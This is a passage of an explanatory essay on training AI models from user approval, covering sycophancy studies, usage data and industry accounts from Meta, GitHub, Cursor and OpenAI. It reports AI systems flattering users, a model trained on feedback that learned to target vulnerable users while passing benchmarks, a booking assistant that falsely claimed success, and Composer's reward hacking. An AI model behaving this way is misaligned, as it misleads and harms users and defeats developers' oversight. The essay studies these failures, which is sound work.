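The two explanations imply different risks for generators. Standard training on picks scores each answer separately, so a model isn't rewarded for changing what the user will want next week. If Russell is right, the danger should be greater for assistants trained on return visits or months of interaction, and should grow with the model's ability to plan. If the simpler explanation is right, training on single picks is enough to produce the whole problem.

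People's tastes can also shift when no model has an incentive to shift them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add one rule to Ferbach and colleagues' retraining process. After each round, users' tastes move a fraction β of the way towards the average of what the model now produces:

new tastes = (1 − β) × old tastes + β × average features of the new output

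If the developer trains only on picks, any option that starts far enough ahead in both the model's output and users' tastes becomes the only thing the model makes and the thing users like best. Which option wins can depend on where the process began. With enough reference data in every round, the system always settles in the same place, wherever it started. Wei and colleagues assume that people come to like what they see often, and they cite research in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions. Their assumption leaves out that people also tire of things.

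Such drift would complicate a remedy that Stray, Vendrov and colleagues propose for feeds. They suggest showing people a summary of what a system recommended over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well the recommendations matched their goals. A company could do the same with the code or advice that people accepted from an assistant. But a programmer who has grown used to type B may sincerely rate it highly a month later, so the company would also need ratings from programmers who had not been using the assistant.

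## Experiments and usage data on what people approve of in AI answers

People show approval of an AI answer by clicking a thumbs-up, rating it highly or saying they would use the system again. To find out whether approval can mislead the way clicks on a feed do, researchers need a separate measure of whether the answer was good for the person who liked it. Most have looked for such a measure in personal advice, where a bad answer is harder to recognize than a bug in a program.

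### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with people on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what is warranted. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

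The paper's summary states that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which understates the difference because the figure is a gap in percentage points. Human advisers endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, while the models did so about 87% of the time on average, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder reports that the models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

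These percentages cover only answers that took an explicit position, which the typical model did on just 885 of the 3,027 requests. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, the researchers counted the remaining answers in several ways, and the models still endorsed users far more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. Random guessing would have produced a rate of 50%, and the sample contained no posters who were in the right, so this result alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes them by presenting the same conflict as told by each side and counting how often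 a model clears both narrators. A model that guessed would clear both about a quarter of the time, while one that always sided with the narrator would do so every time.

Cheng and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025. Developers have since replaced these three models, so current chatbots may flatter more or less than the ones tested, but people's reactions to flattery are less likely to have changed.

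### Preferring the answer that says you were right

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, registering their analyses in advance. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a conflict with another person. They read a reply saying they were in the right or in the wrong, then wrote a message to the other person. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

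In the third experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the affirming version changed people's answers compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
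| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, where they knew more than the chatbot did. In the live chat, willingness to apologize or make amends fell by about 10% (95% confidence interval: 0.22 to 0.75 points). An exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person found a clearer difference. Participants apologized or admitted fault in 75% of cases if they had received criticism, compared with 50% if they had received affirmation.

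Training can magnify even a modest difference in approval like this one. The confidence interval for rated quality in the live chat implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the affirming chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the critical one about 59% of the time. Those odds, 1.4 to 1, are close to the 1.5 to 1 that led type B to dominate the coding assistant's output in the previous section.

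In the study's first two experiments, participants had time to think, because they wrote down their impression of the reply and composed a message before rating anything, but they still preferred affirmation. They had heard only one side of the story, usually their own. Slowing down people's choices may therefore do little good when they have no new information about whether the advice was sound.

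Participants gave lower ratings to replies they thought an AI had written, but those replies influenced them just as much. The influence was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective, and many participants described the affirming chatbot as "fair" or "honest". Mistaking affirmation for fairness is more worrying than simply liking compliments, because fairness is a reasonable thing to want from an adviser.

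### Objections to the experiments

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questions the comparison with humans. Strangers on Reddit have no relationship to protect. In a passage quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng points out that friends and colleagues also flatter. A chatbot could therefore be much more agreeable than Reddit without being more agreeable than the people someone would otherwise ask.

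In their response, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no single human baseline is right, since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They chose outsiders with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often expect AI to be neutral. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results, but it is still unknown whether judgements from close friends would too.

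Meng also worries that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic. In the first experiment, however, a warm tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from the verdict, so a developer could change the verdict and keep the warmth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) similarly finds that, among the parts of sycophantic behaviour, excitement is associated with positive perceptions of a chatbot but obsequiousness is not. But it also finds that sycophancy overlaps with empathy, so separating the two may be difficult in practice.

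A more serious limitation is that the experiments had no neutral condition. A commenter in a thread about the paper on the forum Tildes quotes the instructions for the live chat, which told GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The percentages in the paper imply that people's average rating of how right they were was about 5.2 out of 7 after affirmation and 4.2 after criticism. They might have given the same 5.2 without talking to anyone. In that case, the affirming chatbot did not make them more self-righteous, and the critical one persuaded some of them that they were less in the right. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as agreement.

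The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, so some participants were probably in the right and had no reason to apologize. Nobody asked participants a month later whether they were glad of the advice. The experiments therefore show that people approve of answers that make them less conciliatory, which outsiders have good reason to dislike, but not that the users were worse off by their own considered view.

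*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a later project, comes closer to measuring that. It reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. In one, participants talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a fourth group used no AI. Sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. If flattery makes people enjoy their friends less, it harms users as well as the people they have wronged.

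It also matters whether people act on advice they like. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In another study, people were much less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Users therefore check advice to some extent, but a fluent chatbot can usually give good reasons for telling them they were right.

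### Approval in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments can show the short-term effects of flattery on volunteers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

In their terms, a conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince the person that the forest is worthless scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

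A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that this kind of harm could occur. One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated each type of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of those given by people. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement.

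Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases a day.

Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development. This pattern would fit the idea that such cases are more common where people can't check the answer. But part of the difference comes from how the cases are defined, because deciding how to write a function seldom involves anyone's values.

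To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers turned to more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in flagged conversations with the share in all rated conversations:

| Type | Example of a severe case | Approval when the potential was moderate or severe | Approval when the user showed signs of actual harm |
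|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the AI for moral judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Above average | Well below average |

The last column counts only conversations that contained evidence of harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The low approval in these conversations fits the prediction that approval becomes a better guide once people have experienced the consequences, but it is weak evidence because people who complain in a conversation are likely to rate it badly anyway.

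Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators and still thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Such users might give the same thumbs-up if a company waited a month to ask them.

Such signs of harm appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time and would miss someone who sent a message, regretted it and never mentioned it to Claude again.

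### Who clicks the thumbs

Only some users rate their conversations, and they choose which ones to rate, so flagged conversations could get higher approval even if users liked them no better than others. Suppose people are satisfied with 800 of every 1,000 conversations, flagged or not. In ordinary conversations, 1% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating, so 80% of ratings are positive. In flagged conversations, satisfied users are more emotionally involved and 2% of them leave a rating, while the rate for dissatisfied users stays at 1%. That gives 16 positive ratings and 2 negative ones, so 89% are positive.

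A model trained on the ratings would be shaped by that 89% whether or not it reflected satisfaction. This kind of selection therefore weakens the claim that users prefer such conversations, but not the claim that training on thumbs-up data would reward them.

The mix of subjects could also mislead. Code failures are easy to see and draw complaints, which lowers the average rating against which personal advice is compared. This probably isn't the main explanation, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area. They also note that a rating applies to a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Cheng and colleagues addressed the second problem by assigning answers at random, and they still found higher approval for affirming answers.

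In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. New Claude models came out around then, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. People also have fewer plain failures to complain about as models improve, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

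Developers seldom train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the reward models that Anthropic trains to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select the best answer from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among those selected stayed about the same as the sets grew. It should have risen if the reward model favoured such answers, as users' thumbs-up ratings do, and fallen if it penalised them.

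On these prompts, Anthropic's other training goals had apparently cancelled out the influence of user approval, but not reversed it. The prompts were artificial, and the AI model that graded the answers sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference. The test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### Training on approval from a vulnerable minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on approval to see how its behavior would change, which none of the research above did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with a small language model that had already had safety training, and had other models play users who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, they retrained the small model on the ratings.

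When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. The researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful validation could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from cues in their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful impulses and continued to give everyone else sensible advice.

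A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 70% of all users approve of a sensible answer, while 95% of the vulnerable 2% and only 20% of the rest approve of a harmful one. If the model gives everyone the harmful answer, average approval drops to 21.5%. If it gives the harmful answer only to the vulnerable users and the sensible one to everyone else, average approval rises to 70.5%. Training on approval therefore rewards targeting the vulnerable users, and a company running an A/B test would see a gain of half a percentage point.

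This is worse than the problem predicted from feeds, in which everyone receives the same answer and it harms a few people. A tester posing as an ordinary user would see the harmful answer in that case, but here would see a well-behaved assistant. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks on the model trained with 2% gameable users, and it scored no differently from the original model.

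The remedies they tried were not reliable either. Adding conventional safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a simulated ticket-booking service, though, the assistant trained with this filter learned to talk customers out of booking, instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, as it had learned to do without the filter.

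Simulated users can show what a training method does with a given pattern of approval, but not how many real people approve in that way, because the researchers chose the pattern. Real users also rate few of their conversations, give mixed signals about themselves, and may complain or leave. The cues that distinguished gullible users from independent ones may have been much clearer than those in real chats, although the researchers found that the exact cues made little difference.

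The usage data make it plausible that a minority of users are vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations, and disempowerment potential was more common in those conversations. But people in a crisis may ask Claude more often to reassure them and make decisions for them, so this doesn't show that training taught Claude to treat vulnerable users differently.

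Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation affected people across ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI. This also complicates the prediction, because susceptibility to mild harm does not seem to be limited to a minority. The combined evidence suggests that many people become slightly more stubborn, while a few adopt delusions or make decisions they regret.

### Upvotes and side-by-side choices

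A model could learn quite different habits from different forms of approval. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and sorted them into four levels of engagement. They then asked four families of AI models to answer a sample of the questions, writing one answer aimed at each level.

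Another AI model scored every answer on logic (claims, evidence and explanation), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (striking or memorable wording). Its scores closely matched those of human readers. To increase engagement, the models added reasons, evidence and step-by-step explanations. But among real answers, those with more emotional appeal and memorable wording tended to get more votes, while those with more explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer.

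The researchers trained simple predictors on these scores to see whether what counts as engaging in one set of answers also does so in the other:

| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation | Finds the top answer out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | AI answers | 0.95 | 90% |
| Real answers | AI answers | 0.76 | 80% |
| AI answers | Real answers | −0.07 | 25% |

A predictor trained on AI answers did no better than chance at finding the most popular real answer. A predictor trained on real answers worked fairly well on AI ones, so the models probably add some of what readers reward, along with a lot of reasoning that readers don't reward.

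When asked to write for engagement, the models produced answers more like careful essays than clickbait. This is only weak evidence against the comparison with feeds, because the researchers did not train the models on votes. A model trained on which answers win votes would presumably learn that emotion wins more of them than evidence does.

People also chose differently when they compared two answers directly. In 134 comparisons between a real answer and an unedited AI answer, 100 annotators preferred the AI's answer 60% of the time, although they could usually tell which one a person had written. The real answers may have included unpopular ones, which would make them easier to beat. Still, readers who scroll past an explanation may well choose it when asked to compare it with an anecdote.

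Votes and side-by-side choices also come from people in different positions. A voter is usually a bystander looking for something interesting to read, and an annotator is doing a job. Neither is the person who asked the question and is affected by the answer. Zhang and colleagues did not ask that person anything, so we can't tell from their results whether the emotional or the reasoned answers did more good.

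## Deployed generators trained on clicks, acceptances and ratings

Williams and colleagues trained a small model on approval from simulated users. Meta, GitHub, Cursor and OpenAI have used clicks, acceptances and ratings from real people to shape products, and have published accounts of the results. Engineers mostly write about faults they have noticed and fixed, so these accounts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

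### AdLlama and clicks on advertisements

Facebook offers advertisers a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types an ad, the tool suggests other wordings, and the advertiser selects up to five versions to run, editing them if necessary. Meta's delivery system then tends to show the versions that perform best. The tool's first model imitated curated ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks.

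The clicks came from an older feature that let advertisers write several texts of their own for the same ad. The image, title and intended audience stayed the same, so the engineers could compare the texts by click rate (clicks per view). They formed about 7 million pairs from texts with at least 2,000 views and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred. They then trained a reward model on these pairs. On pairs it had not seen, it identified the text with the higher click rate 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

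The engineers then had the language model write ads, and adjusted it to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

*r* − β × drift − α × length

Here *r* is the reward model's score. Drift measures how much more likely the new model is to write the text than the model it started from, and length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words). The engineers set β and α. In an invented example, β is 0.1 and α is 0.005. A flashy text with a score of 1.5, a drift of 4 and 120 tokens gets 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.5. A plainer text with a score of 1.2, a drift of 2 and 60 tokens gets 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.7, so training favours the plainer one.

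The penalties did not fully protect quality. As training went on, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The engineers therefore used an earlier version of the ad generator, which they chose using a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

Meta tested AdLlama against an imitation model for ten weeks in early 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, about 3.3% instead of 3.1%, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of roughly 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, although they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The extra variations may also explain part of the higher click rate, since they gave the delivery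 system more to choose from.

In this product, Facebook users click on the ads, advertisers choose the wording, and both advertisers and Meta earn money if the ads work. Training used only the clicks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later version could also consider how likely advertisers are to select a text.

Nobody measured whether the ads served the people who read them. A click from a reader who falls for a misleading promise and leaves at once counts as much as a click from a reader who finds a book they wanted. Even for advertisers, clicks are a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. AdLlama also had only a single round of training, on ads that people had written, so the test can't show what would happen if Meta kept retraining the model on clicks on the model's own ads.

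### Copilot and the acceptance rate

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized it for the highest acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A suggestion that only finishes the current line is quick to approve but saves little typing.

GitHub added other targets, including the number of characters that programmers accept and then keep. Suppose programmers accept 40% of 10-character suggestions and keep all the text they accept, but accept only 20% of 80-character suggestions and later delete a quarter of the accepted text. The short suggestions have twice the acceptance rate, but each one shown adds an average of 0.40 × 10 = 4 characters that programmers keep, while each long one adds 0.20 × 80 × 0.75 = 12.

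With the newer model, programmers accepted and kept 20% more suggested characters, and the acceptance rate rose by 12%. The model also responded 35% faster, so some of the improvement may come from suggestions arriving before programmers had typed the code themselves.

GitHub uses these figures to decide which model to release. In training, it rewards the model for code that is valid, relevant and helpful. That reward was flawed too. An early version of the model wrote overly long completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Counting retained characters might not have caught this, since programmers may leave pointless comments in place.

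Retention is better evidence of quality than acceptance because the programmer has had more time with the code before deciding whether to keep it. It still doesn't reveal faults the programmer hasn't noticed, such as security holes.

### Cursor Tab and when to stay silent

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next change. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it directly on which suggestions people accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple set of rewards:

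- 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and showing one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Showing nothing earns zero, so a model that maximizes its reward will show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's staff choose this threshold, much as X's staff choose the weight of a reply. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

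This method requires fresh data because the calculation that improves the model assumes that the current version made the suggestions. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day and needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll one out and collect the next batch of responses.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If we multiply the two changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly moved. GitHub reports similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature that proposes changes anywhere in a file:

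| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edits, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edits, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edits, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In three of the four releases, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while people accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from Cursor's old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one and reject about 487 instead of 700. That is an improvement, but the acceptance rate makes it look as if the suggestions had become much more useful. GitHub's users also disagreed about how many suggestions they wanted, and some asked for more.

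Acceptance also depends a lot on who sees the suggestion. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Two of the best predictors of acceptance were how often the programmer had accepted suggestions before and which version of the editor they were using. A model that follows a 25% rule could therefore show more weak suggestions to people who accept almost anything and withhold good ones from people who rarely accept.

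### Composer and its reward

Cursor's Composer is an agent that can read files, run commands and edit code across a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. The company collects billions of tokens from sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it against a set of tests. It can release a new version every five hours.

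In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. Responses also arrived 10.3% sooner, which may itself have pleased users.

Composer also learned two ways to earn reward without helping anyone. The first involved tool calls, which Composer has to make to do things like open a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer could avoid the penalty for failure by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail. Training made such calls more common, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

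In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. This exploit was harder to recognize than a broken tool call because asking is often the right thing to do. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

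In both exploits, Composer improved its score by changing which of its attempts counted, without needing to fool the programmer. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done notice when the model doesn't help. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the model.

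The argument holds for failures that users can see. If an edit has a hidden fault, users keep it and don't complain, so it would improve both of Cursor's measures of quality. Cursor currently receives most feedback within an hour of an edit. The company expects agents to take on longer tasks, with users judging the complete result. That may give users more evidence to judge by, but also more code to check.

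### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained on users' choices well before the update that caused trouble. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on which answers users preferred. Sam Schechner and colleagues described this training in a Wall Street Journal report, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But people loved them on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and one person who worked on GPT-4o described a "wow" increase in daily users. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

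The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI released them together on 24 and 25 April, and ChatGPT began to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. When one user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential.

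OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, in A/B tests that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The results were good, which is unsurprising because the training had rewarded answers that earned approval and the tests also measured approval. OpenAI's other evaluations covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and safety, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

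Return visits gave the same misleading result, although platforms have often treated retention as a better guide than clicks. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that people who tried the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI withdrew that version within days.

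According to OpenAI, some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going and set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released the update because user metrics were good.

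Users began complaining almost immediately. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began to restore the previous version on Monday, 28 April. The complaints came from the most vocal users, so most people may still have liked the update. People may also enjoy praise in one answer but tire of it by the twentieth. OpenAI favoured an explanation like this in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

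Users quickly made OpenAI withdraw flattery that was obvious enough to mock. The version it restored, called GG, was still sycophantic, though less so. Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to the judgement of people who try a model before launch. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The company later said it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

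OpenAI kept learning from users. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. OpenAI said it continuously trains this part of the system on signals including when people switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. In October, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. In a December memo, Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals". The Journal reports that he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it.

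GPT-5 was less agreeable, and many people disliked the change. Some said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. When the company prepared to retire it in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026). These users still wanted the model after many months, so waiting for their considered view would not have led OpenAI to remove it. They may have benefited from it, or it may have changed what they wanted from a companion.

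Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users in a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. We can't tell from either figure how many of these people would have been ill anyway, and OpenAI and some others say the causal role of chatbots is still unclear. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for crises that built up over months.

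### Hearts in Meta AI

Meta has published a more controlled test of training on approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with existing reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Meta had trained on expert annotators' judgements.

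Three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight their training gave to hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three.

| | Hearts ignored | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions in a live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The 28% increase is about 280 more hearts per million messages. It is harder to say how much worse the answers became, because a reward model's score has no natural unit.

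The use of "bye" rose because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and training then produced more farewells, including in conversations the user had not finished. In one example, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to somebody typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

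The model's behavior thus depends on which action the company records. A model trained to win approval can end conversations early, while one trained on return visits may prolong them. The heart model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

Han and colleagues consider the version with a weight of 0.1 a reasonable compromise. They suggest in future counting hearts only when an answer already scores highly for helpfulness, so that charm could not make up for uselessness.

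### Chat characters trained for engagement

Meta also lets people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, developed with engagement as the declared goal. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on these rankings guided most of the training. Other models predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and engineers used these predictions to select training examples.

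Meta released eight of the versions between August 2024 and April 2025 and tested each for seven days. Seven of the eight increased engagement. For example, the fourteenth version raised a measure of how regularly people used the characters by 8.8% and a measure of how much active users engaged with them by 11.2%.

Active users engaged 2.9% less with the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot, although a reward model trained on users' conversations rated its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. The new version also used far more emojis. Training had exploited mistakes in the reward model, as it had when AdLlama's ads became repetitive. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated the new replies higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. Meta now treats a disagreement between the two reward models as a warning, and tries to keep a new version's win rate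 under the first one below 65%.

The live test revealed this fault because real users did not behave as the model had predicted. It could not have identified a character that people talked to for longer than they wanted, because the test would have counted that as a success. The test also lasted only seven days, too short to reveal effects that take months to appear, as some did at YouTube.

### How the predictions fare

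The best-supported prediction is that generators learn whatever gets their output chosen, including features unrelated to its quality. Flattery and farewells are clear examples from live products. Copilot's short suggestions also fit, though they show the effect of a poorly chosen target more than of training on individual choices. The prediction doesn't cover Composer's exploits, which came from gaps in how Cursor recorded failures rather than from anything that appealed to users.

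These products also support and refine the prediction that a test using the same choices will miss the loss. Live tests can show that a reward model has mispredicted what people will do, as Meta's tests did with the twelfth version of its characters, but not that people's actions are a poor guide to what is good for them. OpenAI's testers and Meta's helpfulness scores picked up problems that approval did not, because their assessments were based on a different standard.

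It is less certain that the gap is widest where people choose quickly and the consequences come late. Coding companies have found more trustworthy signals than chatbot companies, because they can check whether an edit stays in the code and whether the program runs. But no company reported how much accepted code later turned out to be faulty, so the losses in coding could be larger than they appear. People complained about GPT-4o's obvious flattery within two days, but its effects on people's decisions could have taken much longer to show.

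The prediction that harm falls mostly on a susceptible minority is plausible but unproven. The crises the New York Times found are consistent with it, and Altman has said that a very small percentage of people in fragile mental states can have serious problems. To test it, a company would have to compare how such people fare with two versions of a model, and none of these companies has published that comparison.

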